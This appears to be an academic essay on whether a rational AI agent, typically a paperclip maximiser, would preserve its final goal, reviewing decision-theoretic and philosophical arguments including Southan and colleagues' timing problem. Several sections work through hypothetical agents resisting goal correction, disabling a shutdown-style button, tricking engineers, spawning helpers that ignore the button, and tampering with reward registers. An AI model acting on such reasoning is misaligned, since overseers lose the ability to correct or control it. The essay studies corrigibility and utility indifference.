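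A further assumption is that whether the agent has modified itself does not directly affect its utility or what it observes next. This assumption matters most for whether changing a goal can ever serve that goal, because it means a change can affect utility only through the agent's later actions. If another goal would lead the agent to act in a way that produced more paperclips, the agent could act that way without changing its goal.

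This reply doesn't work if other people respond to the goal itself. Suppose a supplier can read the agent's code and will send wire only to an agent that values keeping promises. The agent can't get the wire by acting like an honest agent, because the supplier checks its code rather than its behaviour. The assumption rules out cases like this, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The model doesn't cover Gallow's buttons, for a different reason. In the model, the agent chooses its action and its next goal separately, which Gallow's agent can't do. If it could, it would press the left button every time and keep its goal.

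Omohundro allows for exceptions of this kind, which he says all arise because an agent's utility function is a physical thing. It takes up storage, and others may be able to inspect it. In one of his examples, an agent's utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero, so its best plan is to overwrite that function. He calls this goal "very obscure", but an agent that followed the plan would be evaluating the result by its present goal.

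### When does the present-goal rule allow a change?

An agent that evaluates by its present goal is indifferent to a change of goal that leaves the expected number of paperclips the same. This can happen when the new goal leads to the same actions. Suppose the maximiser can make either 100 paperclips or 300 staples a day, and considers adding some weight to staples. If each staple is worth a quarter of a paperclip, a day of making staples scores 75 and a day of making paperclips scores 100. The changed agent would still make only paperclips, so the present agent has no reason to object. If each staple is worth half a paperclip, a day of making staples scores 150. The changed agent would make only staples, so the present agent refuses the change.

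An agent may also be unable to do anything more for its present goal. Once a paperclip maximiser has used the last of its wire and can't get any more, it will make no more paperclips whatever its goal is. Judged by its present goal, switching to valuing staples is then no better or worse than continuing to value paperclips.

Even a small chance of making more paperclips would end this indifference. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will deliver wire for another 1,000 paperclips, giving up its goal loses 10 paperclips in expectation. A highly intelligent agent would rarely be certain that its goal could never matter again. To be indifferent, it would also have to be certain that the changed agent would not reduce the number of paperclips, for example by melting down existing ones to make staples.

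### Agents that look only one step ahead

The realistic agent's score has two parts: the utility of the next step and a discounted value for everything after it. A change of goal affects only the second part, because the agent with the new goal doesn't take over until the next step is finished. Everitt and colleagues require the discount factor to be above zero, so their agent always gives some weight to later steps.

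Suppose a maximiser makes 100 paperclips a day but counts only today's. If someone offers it wire for one extra paperclip today in return for switching to staples tonight, it accepts, since 101 is more than 100. Over ten days it makes 101 paperclips instead of the 1,000 it would have made by keeping its goal.

The less the agent discounts future paperclips, the more extra paperclips it must be offered today to switch goals. If it keeps its goal, the nine later days will bring 900 paperclips, so an agent that doesn't discount at all would want more than 900 extra today in return for switching. If each day counts half as much as the day before, those 900 are worth just under 100 paperclips today, so an offer of 100 is enough.

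An agent that counts only today's paperclips seems never to have been a paperclip maximiser, since its final goal is as many paperclips as possible today. But an agent that cares about every paperclip could make the same mistake if it could only predict one day ahead. Chess programs have a similar problem. They can't search to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is.

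The maximiser could do the same by adding an estimate for the later days. This would protect its goal only if the estimate depends on which goal the agent will have. If the agent assumes that each working machine makes 100 paperclips a day, its estimate will be the same before and after a switch to staples. The agent then makes the ignorant agent's mistake, even though it cares about the long run.

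### Wireheading and redefining "paperclip"

People often worry that a very intelligent agent would stop doing anything useful and give itself a perfect score. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats refused food and kept pressing a button that stimulated their pleasure centres through implanted wires. If a paperclip maximiser did this, it would seem to have failed to preserve its goal.

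Suppose a machine keeps a count of its paperclips in a register, and one day it writes a trillion into the register and stops making paperclips. If its final goal was to have as many paperclips as possible, this was a mistake, because changing the number adds no paperclips. If its final goal was to make the number in the register as large as possible, the change served that goal. Making paperclips was only a subgoal, and the machine found a quicker way to raise the number. Its final goal stayed the same. The people watching it were wrong about that goal, and they couldn't have learned this from its behaviour while making paperclips was the only way to raise the number.

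Omohundro gives the same diagnosis of a chess robot with a register that records its wins, and says that the problem goes away if the utility function is about what should happen in the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

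Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for when an agent tampers with the evidence or reward from its environment. They distinguish this from hedonistic self-modification, in which the agent changes its utility function. Their theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out tampering. The chess program wouldn't set its own utility to 1, but if its utility is the reward it receives, it might still alter the chessboard program to receive the reward for winning without winning. They cite earlier work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that models this possibility.

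An agent might also try to raise its score by counting grains of sand as paperclips. It would favour this change if it evaluated by its later goal, because a beach would then give it an enormous score. An agent that evaluates by its present goal would reject the change, because once it counted sand it would stop bending wire and make fewer of what it now calls paperclips.

This reply is only as good as the agent's present definition. The agent can easily use its present goal to reject sand, but it can't use that goal to reject clips 20 nanometres long unless the definition already settles whether they count. If it doesn't, the agent has to interpret its goal, and it can't choose an interpretation just by evaluating futures with its present goal. An agent that chooses an interpretation because it allows a higher count has started to behave like a hedonistic agent, while one that asks what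 best fits the rest of its definition has not, although the two might reach the same answer.

Someone could test which kind of agent they have by offering to let it write any number into its register, or count sand, and telling it truthfully what would happen to real paperclips. An agent that cares about paperclips in the world will refuse even if nobody would ever find out.

### Making the agent indifferent to a change

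An agent that evaluates futures by its present goal will protect that goal whether or not it is a good one. Everitt and colleagues list situations in which this is a disadvantage. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned to update the function as the agent learned more about what they wanted, it will try to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove any instruction to explore. For example, the designers might tell it to spend one day in ten on an unfamiliar machine. If it expects to make 50 paperclips on that day instead of the usual 100, following the instruction would reduce its expected ten-day total from 1,000 to 950, so it will delete the instruction.

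Suppose the engineers have a button that changes the agent's goal from paperclips to staples before the first day. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance they will press it, it expects 900 paperclips. It would therefore use up to 99 paperclips' worth of wire to disable the button. An agent that evaluates by its later goal has the opposite fault, because it would score 3,000 if the goal changed. It would press the button itself or trick the engineers into pressing it.

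A third rule, proposed by Armstrong and known as utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's score when the button is pressed, so that the agent expects the same score whether or not it is pressed. The correction is the number of paperclips the agent would expect without the press minus the number it would expect with it, which here is 1,000 − 0 = 1,000.

| Event | Paperclips | Correction | Total score |
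|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers leave the button alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The engineers press the button | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The designers could instead count staples after the button is pressed. The correction would then be 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000, and the total would again be 1,000. In both versions, the agent has no reason to spend wire on disabling the button or to trick anyone into pressing it. If someone does press it, the agent starts making staples.

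An agent that doesn't mind whether the button is pressed has no reason to protect the button. If the button contains enough wire for one paperclip, the agent will take it apart, since 1,001 paperclips is more than 1,000. It would also be willing to build helper machines that ignore the button and keep making paperclips after the engineers have pressed it. These helpers would reduce the effect of the correction by exactly as much as they increased the number of paperclips.

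The agent also plans, in effect, as though the button will never be pressed. Suppose it could make one extra paperclip by melting down the staple machine. It would then have 1,001 paperclips if nobody pressed the button, and the correction would bring its score up to 1,001 if somebody did. It therefore melts the machine down, even if it is 99% sure that the engineers are about to press the button and will then want 3,000 staples.

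A simple version of the correction can even give the agent a reason to want the button pressed in some situations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a delivery of wire will arrive. The agent will make 2,000 paperclips if it does and none if it doesn't, so it expects to make 1,000. It arranges for the engineers to press the button if the delivery fails and leave it alone otherwise. The expected number of paperclips without a press is now 2,000, and the correction raises the agent's score to 2,000 when the engineers do press the button. The agent's expected score has doubled, although it has done nothing to make more paperclips.

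Basing the correction on what would have happened in the same circumstances if nobody had pressed the button removes this incentive. If the delivery fails, the agent would have made no paperclips anyway, so the correction is zero and the expected score goes back to 1,000. But the agent then needs a reliable way to work out what would have happened, and it still has no reason to maintain the button or the staple machine.

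### Do most goals favour their own preservation?

Bostrom and Omohundro expect almost any intelligent agent to protect its goal. Gallow tests this with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes that her desires are drawn at random from all those she could have, and asks which choices are more likely than not to be rational for her.

In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. If Sia's desires are random, she is as likely to favour one as the other. But Gallow finds that when she will have further choices to make, she is biased towards preserving her desires. He also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, the other items on Bostrom's list.

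A small calculation shows how a bias towards preserving desires can arise. Suppose that if Sia keeps her desires, she will later choose between outcomes A and B. If she lets someone replace them with new random desires, her later self will choose between C and D. The values of the four outcomes to the present Sia are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever of A and B she likes better. If she gives them up, her later self is as likely to pick C as D, so that option is worth the average of C and D to her now. Keeping her desires is the better option about 71% of the time, because that is how often the better of two random numbers beats the average of two others. If a coin toss settled the later choice in both cases, the figure would be 50%, so the extra 21 percentage points come from having someone with her present desires make the later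 choice.

In the other 29% of cases, C and D are so much better than A and B that Sia would accept new desires to reach them. So this bias is much weaker than a rule that every agent protects its goal. Gallow claims only that the bias makes some choices more likely than not when we know nothing about what an agent wants.

We may well know more than that. Gallow recognises that an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than something random, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument. We know exactly what the paperclip maximiser wants, so the proportion of possible agents that would keep their goals is irrelevant. Its choice depends on how many paperclips it expects from keeping its goal and how many from each available change.

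## Is giving up a goal a failure to take the means to it?

An agent that judges every future by its present goal will usually keep that goal, but this doesn't settle whether an agent that gave up its goal would be making a mistake. Bostrom and Omohundro think it normally would, because it would lose its best chance of achieving that goal. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it would not.

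An ends-rational agent might give up a goal because it found a good reason to. But people who believe the orthogonality thesis can't assume that a superintelligence is ends-rational. Southan and colleagues therefore ask whether means-rationality alone, which concerns only how well an agent pursues the ends it has, would require a superintelligence to keep its goal.

### What does rationality require of someone with an end?

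Suppose an agent intends to make paperclips today and believes that it will do so only if it intends to order wire. If it has no intention of ordering wire, something has gone wrong. Philosophers usually explain the fault with a means–end requirement, which they can read in two ways:

- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that you must intend a certain means to achieve it, you intend the means.
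- **Narrow scope:** if you intend an end and believe that you must intend a certain means to achieve it, rationality requires you to intend the means.

On the wide-scope reading, the agent violates the requirement if it intends to make paperclips and believes that it has to order wire to do so, but doesn't intend to order any. It can comply by deciding to order wire, by giving up on paperclips, or by dropping the belief, for example after finding a warehouse full of wire. On the narrow-scope reading, it can comply only by deciding to order wire. If it gives up on paperclips, the requirement no longer applies, but the agent hasn't complied with it.

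The main worry about the narrow-scope reading is that it seems to let people create reasons just by adopting goals. In Raz's example from *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim by making it his goal to kill him. On the wide-scope reading, the murderer can satisfy the requirement by giving up his goal. A defender of the narrow-scope reading can reply that being coherent is different from having good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* similarly distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to intend from what they ought to intend.

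The wide-scope reading has the opposite problem, because it treats every way of complying alike. Someone who intends to get fit, and knows that this takes exercise, could comply by exercising or by ceasing to care about fitness. Most of us would see the second as dodging the requirement, at least if she did it only because she couldn't be bothered to exercise.

One could avoid both readings by saying that the reasons for an end are also reasons for the means to it. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects that this goes wrong when several options are rationally permissible. If an agent has equally good reason to make paperclips or staples, it has equally good reason to buy the equipment for either, even after it has settled on paperclips. This approach helps even less with a paperclip maximiser, whose goal may have no reasons behind it. If the maximiser makes a mistake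 by giving up its goal, the mistake must be in how its attitudes fit together.

### Ronya gives up cake

Southan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a woman called Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night, as she gets ready for bed, she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The argument that she has done nothing means-irrational can be set out like this:

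1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.
2. On Monday night Ronya still has her goal, but nobody is offering her cake, so she isn't turning any down.
3. On Tuesday she turns cake down, but eating it is no longer her goal.
4. So there is no time at which she fails to take a required means to a goal she has.
5. So she wasn't means-irrational to give up her goal.

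The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser that switches to valuing staples overnight. The next day it makes 300 staples and no paperclips, as its new goal requires.

Step 3 holds on both readings of the means–end requirement, because neither requires Ronya to eat cake once she has stopped intending to. The wide-scope reading supports the argument better, since it counts giving up the end as a way of complying, but adopting it doesn't settle the dispute. Step 2 is more vulnerable, because critics think Ronya did neglect a means on Monday night, namely keeping her goal.

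Southan and colleagues apply their argument both to agents that abandon their goal and to agents that change it in other ways. The argument needs a further step when an agent keeps its old goal but lets a new one outweigh it. A maximiser that comes to value staples as well, and turns all its wire into them, still cares about paperclips, so we can't excuse it for not making them by saying that it no longer cares about them. We have to say instead that making staples serves its combined goal better.

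### What the argument doesn't claim

Southan defended the paper against critics on the forum LessWrong, in a thread with the same title, *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. He accepts there that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually instrumentally rational. He claims only that means-rationality doesn't prohibit giving the goal up.

He is concerned with agents that change a goal on purpose, not by accident, and he isn't predicting that AI systems will abandon their goals. An AI might keep its goal because someone wrote its code to prevent the goal from being changed, but he says this would have nothing to do with the instrumental convergence thesis.

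Southan allows that an agent could have other kinds of reason to keep a goal. He imagines that the last human on Earth has the goal of having consistent values, then abandons it and adopts inconsistent values. If consistency was good for the person's well-being, giving it up was imprudent, but it wasn't a failure to take the means to a goal. An AI without well-being couldn't make that mistake. Someone who believes that murder is wrong may also have a reason to refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. But Southan replies that the convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so its defenders can't rely on moral realism to show that agents will preserve their goals.

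That reply is a little hasty. Even if there are no objective moral truths, Gandhi can refuse the pill simply because he cares whether people get murdered. Still, Southan is right that a thesis about almost every possible superintelligence can't assume that they all have moral beliefs, and a paperclip maximiser has none that affect what it does.

### Marian's button

Many readers will think that Ronya's mistake came on Monday night. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. One critic in the LessWrong thread makes the objection using a simplified version of another of their examples. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on day 1, she will lose the goal before day 2 and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

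| Time | Does she have the goal? | What does she do? | Is this means-irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, at the button | Yes | Decides not to press it | Disputed |
| Day 1, at the wall | Yes | Paints | No |
| Day 2 | No | Leaves the wall unfinished | No |

The critic says that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses, but she chooses not to. If she had instead needed a tin of paint that she could only buy on day 1, and had chosen not to buy it, nobody would hesitate to call her irrational.

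Southan and colleagues agree about the paint. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack something it needs for its goal. But they make an exception when the thing it will lack is the goal itself. If Marian fails to achieve her goal because she abandoned it, she fails only after it has stopped being her goal.

The critic replies that someone is means-irrational because they don't take the necessary means to their goal, not because they fail to achieve it. On this view, Marian is means-irrational on day 1, when she doesn't take those means, regardless of when she fails to achieve her goal.

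This seems right, because people often take the means to a goal without achieving it, or achieve it without taking the means. If Marian buys good paint and a flood destroys the wall, she fails to achieve her goal but has done nothing irrational. If she forgets to buy paint and a neighbour happens to paint the wall blue, she gets what she wanted despite being careless about the means. Whether she was means-rational depends on what she did and what she believed when she did it. Southan and colleagues' reply shows that she never has an unachieved goal that is still hers, but the critic isn't accusing her of having one.

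They could answer that a goal cannot be a means to itself. Brushes and paint are means because Marian uses them for the sake of her goal, a blue wall. But she could also press a button for the sake of a blue wall. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* proposes that instrumental reasons are reasons to do something for the sake of an end, not merely reasons to do it. Pressing the button would fit that description as well as buying paint does.

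A better defence starts from how people ordinarily change their minds. Someone who gives up learning Italian and sells her textbooks has not obviously made a mistake about means, and we don't say that she should have protected her ambition while she still had it. On the wide-scope reading, she failed to take the means only if, at a single moment, she intended to learn Italian, believed that she had to keep this intention in order to do so, and didn't intend to keep it. She need not have been in that state at any point before she dropped the goal.

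Marian's case is different because she keeps her goal for a while after her decision. For the rest of day 1 she intends the wall to be blue, believes that it won't be unless she presses the button, and doesn't intend to press it. This combination violates the requirement on the wide-scope reading if pressing the button counts as a means. So even on this reading, which is more lenient towards people who give up their ends, changing one's mind on the spot is easier to defend than knowingly letting a goal lapse.

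An artificial agent that changes its goal by editing its own code is in Marian's position, because it has to choose the edit while it still has the old goal. The gap may last only a fraction of a second. The learner of Italian had other things to do with her evenings and presumably weighed them against Italian, whereas a paperclip maximiser has nothing to weigh against paperclips.

The critic makes the example too easy in one respect, by stipulating that the wall won't be blue unless Marian keeps her goal. In practice she might hire a painter on day 1, and then keeping her goal would be useful but not necessary. The means–end requirement as stated above covers only means that the agent believes to be necessary. But a maximiser's end is to bring about as many paperclips as possible, which it can't do if it omits something that would add even one more. Suppose it could build a factory that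 would make 500 paperclips unsupervised after its goal had changed, or 900 if it kept its goal and ran the factory itself. Keeping its goal would then be necessary for making 900 paperclips, though not for making 500.

### Can a failure matter after the goal has gone?

The exception Southan and colleagues make rests on the general idea that a failure doesn't count against an agent that no longer has the goal when the failure happens. This idea has consequences well beyond goal preservation.

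Suppose a mother wants her children to have enough money after her death. She can afford life insurance and knows that nothing else will provide for them, but she doesn't bother to buy it. By the time the children run out of money, she is dead and has no goals. It would still be odd to conclude that she took all the means her goal required, because the fault in what she did can't depend on whether she lives to see the result.

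Or suppose a paperclip maximiser knows that its goal will change to staples at midnight and can't prevent this. It has an automatic factory that will make 1,000 paperclips overnight and then shut down. At eleven o'clock it notices that the factory will jam just after midnight unless it tightens a bolt, which would take the wire for one paperclip. It still wants as many paperclips as possible, and tightening the bolt would add 999 of them. But if later failures don't matter, it has no instrumental reason to tighten the bolt. It could even smash the factory, provided that it lost no paperclips before midnight as a result.

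Southan and colleagues could accept that the mother and the maximiser are both irrational, since insurance and a bolt are ordinary means and their exception covers only cases in which the missing means is the goal itself. But then they need a reason for restricting the exception this way. The reason can't be that the failure comes after the goal is gone, because that is equally true of the mother and the maximiser.

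They could instead give up the restriction and extend the argument to Bostrom's other subgoals, most obviously self-preservation. An agent that lets someone destroy it makes no more paperclips, but by the time it fails to make them it no longer exists, so it has no goal to fail at. The timing problem would then imply that means-rationality doesn't require a paperclip maximiser to prevent its own destruction. Someone who already doubts the convergence thesis might welcome this. Others will take it as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, because an agent whose only goal is to bring about paperclips would have allowed the loss of a million of them, and we would have no grounds for criticising how it pursued that goal.

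### Counting only one's own failures

Another commenter restated Ronya's goal as minimising the number of times that someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. That number will be zero if she keeps the goal, and one on Tuesday alone if she gives it up. So on Monday night she should keep the goal.

Southan replied that the number of failures is zero either way. If Ronya gives up the goal, she fails on Tuesday when judged by "the goal" but not when judged by "her goal", because the goal is no longer hers. He added that cake isn't the best example for this point.

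The commenter thought this must mean either that Ronya ignores the future, like an agent that counts only today's paperclips, or that she judges the future by whatever goal she will have then. Southan accepted neither description. He said that she could use her present goal to evaluate the future, yet treat Tuesday's failure as irrelevant because she won't have that goal by then. He conceded that the commenter might still say this isn't using her present goal.

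We can clarify this suggestion by turning it into a scoring rule. Suppose a maximiser could make 1,000 paperclips over the next ten days, but expects to lose 50 of them through its own mistakes. If it gives up its goal before the first day, it will make none.

| What the agent counts | Keep the goal | Give up the goal |
|---|---|---|
| All the paperclips it could make but doesn't | 50 | 1,000 |
| Only those it fails to make while it has the goal | 50 | 0 |
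| Paperclips it makes while it has the goal | 950 | 0 |

An agent that tries to keep the first number low will keep its goal, while one that tries to keep the second number low will give its goal up, because an agent with no goal can't fail at it. If the second agent never made mistakes, the second number would be zero in both columns and the agent would be indifferent between keeping its goal and giving it up, as Southan says Ronya can be. An agent that wants the third number to be high will keep its goal, even though, like the second agent, it ignores everything that happens after it stops caring about paperclips.

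Even if an agent disregards what happens once its goal has gone, we still need to know whether it is trying to avoid failures or to bring about successes. Ronya's goal can easily be seen as a rule she must not break, and she can't break a rule that no longer applies to her. "As many paperclips as possible" is more naturally seen as a goal to produce something, and giving it up means producing fewer paperclips.

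Southan would object that he isn't proposing a scoring rule. He says that his argument isn't about any particular utility function, and that abandoning a goal doesn't need to satisfy anything, since the point is that it doesn't dissatisfy anything either. This is a fair answer to the objection that his agents would rush to give themselves easier goals, but it makes it harder to say how a means-rational agent would choose between keeping its goal and giving it up. One commenter says that people have so far tried and failed to find a satisfying formal description of an AI that doesn't mind having its goals modified.

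### What is it to have a goal?

The two sides may mean different things by "goal". Southan defines a goal as an end an agent intends to bring about. We form and drop intentions all the time, and the means–end requirement is only that the intentions and beliefs we have at any one time fit together. Many of his critics think of a goal as a utility function, which scores futures in which the agent has a different goal the same way it scores any others.

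The difference matters most for what Marian wants on day 1. She might want the wall to be blue on day 2 whatever she wants by then, or only if she still wants it to be blue. Many ordinary wants are conditional in the second way. Someone who plans to go swimming on Saturday usually plans to go only if she still feels like it, and if she doesn't, she loses nothing by staying at home.

We could find out which kind of want Marian has by offering to have a painter finish the wall. She would pay a small fee on day 1, and the painter would do the work on day 2, when she will no longer care about it. If she wants the wall to be blue whatever happens to her own wishes, she has a reason to pay. It would be strange for her to pay the painter but refuse to press a free button that would have the same effect. If she sees no point in paying because she won't care by then, her goal was conditional on her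 still caring, and she has no reason to press the button either.

A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips unconditionally, because its utility function depends on how many paperclips there are and not on what the agent will want when they exist. It would sacrifice one paperclip today to have two made after it has stopped caring about them. Giving up its goal would therefore be a mistake, by the standard it uses for every other choice, if doing so meant fewer paperclips overall.

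Southan and colleagues could still maintain that means-rationality is only about intentions, and that an agent is free to drop even an unconditional intention. On that view, the maximiser would no longer be choosing by expected paperclips when it gave up its goal, but this would show only that it had stopped being a maximiser, not that it had been irrational. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "rational". But a critic can also point out that the agent has to choose to drop its intention, and ask what it based that choice on, since it can't have been paperclips.

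The AI safety researcher Seth Herd put a related objection to Southan in the LessWrong thread. He thinks the paper describes a goal that isn't a desire, which he doesn't consider really a goal. He says that if he told his boss he had the goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it, that would be more of a lie than a goal. He takes a goal to involve mechanisms that make a system choose whatever it estimates will achieve the goal. Those mechanisms would also stop the system from choosing to abandon the goal, since abandoning it would prevent the system from achieving it.

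This is a good description of the paperclip maximiser, but it may not fit every agent with a final goal. A machine could use one mechanism to choose how to bend wire and another to revise its goals, and the second might run without any input from the first. While its goal was paperclips, the machine would pursue them with great skill, so it would be odd to deny that it had that goal. Herd's objection works only if the mechanism that pursues the goal also controls revisions to it. Southan agreed that Herd had found the issue he needed to say more about, and said he was already working on a paper about it.

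He also told Herd that timing was no longer the real issue. His supervisor persuaded him of this after the journal had asked for revisions, and he rewrote the argument. He kept the title because he worried that the journal might treat a retitled paper as a different one. Readers who find the argument from Ronya's Monday and Tuesday too simple may therefore have been misled by the title.

Another critic distinguishes two kinds of goal. Some agents care about a goal as Gandhi cares about avoiding murder, or as a pure egoist cares about his own pleasure, and they don't want to lose it. Others might have a shallower goal that they wouldn't mind losing. The critic thinks that only the first kind should be called a "terminal goal" (another term for a final goal), and that using the term for the second kind too turns the dispute into one about words.

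Southan prefers the broader definition, which counts anything an agent pursues for its own sake as a final goal, because we can't assume that a superintelligence will care about things as humans do. He also denies that stronger caring would settle whether an agent should protect its goal. He imagines an altruist, Ally, who treats everyone's interests exactly like her own; an egoist, Egon, who wants to satisfy only his own; and an AI whose final goal is to destroy buildings. If someone told him that Ally and Egon should both protect their goals, he would want an explanation, and he doubts he would agree with it.

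If Ally became an egoist, the people she now cares about would get less help, so she has a reason to stay as she is. That reason comes from the content of her goal, not from the mere fact that it is one of her final goals. The building-destroyer has the same kind of reason, since more buildings would be left standing if its goal changed. Neither agent has to value having its goal for its own sake. Southan would answer that these reasons make it sensible to keep the goal but don't make giving it up a failure of means-rationality, which returns the argument to the case of Marian and her button.

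### Would a means-rational agent keep its goal anyway?

Bostrom's claim is about what intelligent agents are likely to do, and it doesn't obviously depend on rationality requiring them to do it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. If so, an agent that tends to do what helps its goal will tend to keep that goal, even if giving it up is permissible. Similarly, a driver who knows that one of two permissible routes home is ten minutes faster will usually take it, and we can predict this without thinking it would be irrational to take the other.

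Southan and colleagues describe instrumental goal preservation as the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. To refute that claim, they would have to show both that giving up a goal breaks no rule and that a means-rational agent has no general tendency to choose the more useful of two permissible options. They can't show the second for a paperclip maximiser, because it always chooses the option with more expected paperclips. Their argument works better against the stronger claim that being means-rational is enough to guarantee that any superintelligence would keep its goal.

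Gallow, who found a bias towards preserving desires, uses a different standard of rationality, under which an act is irrational if another available act has a higher expected value by the agent's present desires. By that standard, an agent would be irrational to give up its desires whenever keeping them has the higher expected value, even though Southan and colleagues would find nothing wrong with its means.

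*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems would resist being switched off, cites both works in a footnote as pushback against the argument from instrumental convergence. It also raises a different difficulty, that survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals taken together. The same is true of goal preservation. But like Thorstad's objection about robbing banks, this difficulty matters only for agents with more than one goal.

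Some critics also argue that the AI systems people actually build will guard their goals, and they cite evidence that current language models already act as if they want to protect their values. One of them adds that humans are roughly like this too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If developers got the values of a powerful system of this kind even slightly wrong, it might conclude that it could serve those values better by gaining power.

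Southan calls this argument plausible, and strong if a superintelligence won't be totally alien. But the argument depends on facts about how people build AI, while Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence, however unlike us. If we know only that an agent has some final goal and is good at finding means to it, we still have to ask whether that goal ranks futures in which the agent no longer has it.

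## Does rationality require keeping the same goals over time?

Suppose an agent wants paperclips on Monday, staples on Tuesday and drawing pins on Wednesday. A machine for making any of these takes two days to set up, so every morning the agent abandons a half-finished machine and starts another, and it never makes anything. But as long as it never foresees the next change, it takes suitable means each day to that day's goal, so it satisfies the means–end requirement. If it is irrational, the fault must lie in how one day's goal relates to the next. Philosophers call a requirement *diachronic* if it links an agent's attitudes at different times, and *synchronic* if it concerns a single time.

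### The case for diachronic requirements

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people need stable plans because they have little time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own later actions. A plan is useful only if we rarely reconsider it. A review of Brian Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a student who wants a degree. She has to choose a subject and stay committed to it long enough to finish the courses.

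A paperclip maximiser would often have this kind of reason to stick to its plans. If rethinking its factory design means making 20 fewer paperclips, and the new design yields only 5 more on average, it should leave the design alone. But the design is only a means to more paperclips, so a reason to keep the design gives the maximiser no extra reason to keep its final goal. Bratman's later work also appeals to self-governance, arguing that a person whose plans stay coherent over time governs her own life, and that she has reason to want this. The maximiser would want to govern itself only if doing so produced more paperclips.

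John Broome defends a more direct requirement, that an intention should persist unless something cancels it, such as the agent reconsidering and deciding differently. On this view, the agent with the half-finished machines is at fault if its intentions vanish overnight, but not if it reconsiders each morning and chooses something new. So Broome's requirement seems to count against accidental changes of goal but permit deliberate ones, like Ronya's decision to give up cake.

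Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms to withstand a desire she expects to have later. If a woman resolves to run every morning, knowing that she will want to stay in bed, Holton argues that it can be rational for her to get up without reconsidering. A maximiser has no competing desires, so it would need a resolution only if it expected its goal to change. But the resolution would then work only if the changed agent still cared about its earlier resolutions, and an agent that cares only about staples does not.

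*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for just one norm of reasoning that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who has decided to spend the summer in Spain must eventually decide where to stay. The maximiser doesn't need this norm. If it has decided to build a factory but hasn't chosen a site, it will choose one when further delay would mean fewer paperclips.

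Sergio Tenenbaum goes further and denies that we can judge an agent's rationality from its attitudes at a single moment. Haase (2023) explains in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination* that Tenenbaum looks instead at actions that take time, such as building a house, including the times when the builder is napping or eating a sandwich. One reason is that people's ends are usually vague at first and become definite only as they pursue them. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent that gave up its goal may have been irrational even if we find nothing wrong with its attitudes at any single moment.

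An agent that changes its goal hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Tenenbaum's only basic principle is that a rational agent takes sufficient means to its ends, which doesn't obviously forbid exchanging one end for another. Haase thinks the theory does imply that it is irrational to abandon *all* one's particular ends, though he finds it hard to see why that should be so. Even if it is, only a maximiser that dropped its goal without replacing it would be at fault, since one that switched to staples would still have an end.

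### The case against them

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that rationality has no diachronic requirements, meaning requirements on how a person's attitudes at different times fit together. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence, with a conference in Frankfurt where different physicists hold different interpretations. Hedden uses evidence to explain why Frank seems irrational and the physicists do not, rather than a requirement to be consistent with oneself over time but not with other people. On his view, the physicists can rationally disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too ought to agree.

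His view combines two claims:

- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes you ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
- **Impartiality:** your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role in determining what attitudes you ought to have as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a puzzle about personal identity. In it, a machine in New York scans and destroys a woman's body, and at the same moment creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if the one in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without settling who she is. Hedden concludes that requirements of rationality shouldn't refer to personal identity over time. He also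 argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state.

Hedden's article is only about belief, but his book covers every requirement of rationality, including any that apply to goals, as Lenman's review, *Reasons without Humans*, makes clear. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so on Hedden's view his beliefs should too, even though no rule forbids changing his mind. A final goal has nothing like evidence to keep it steady, unless there are goals that every agent ought to have. Without such goals, an agent that wants something different every day can be perfectly rational, though it will be very bad at getting what it wants.

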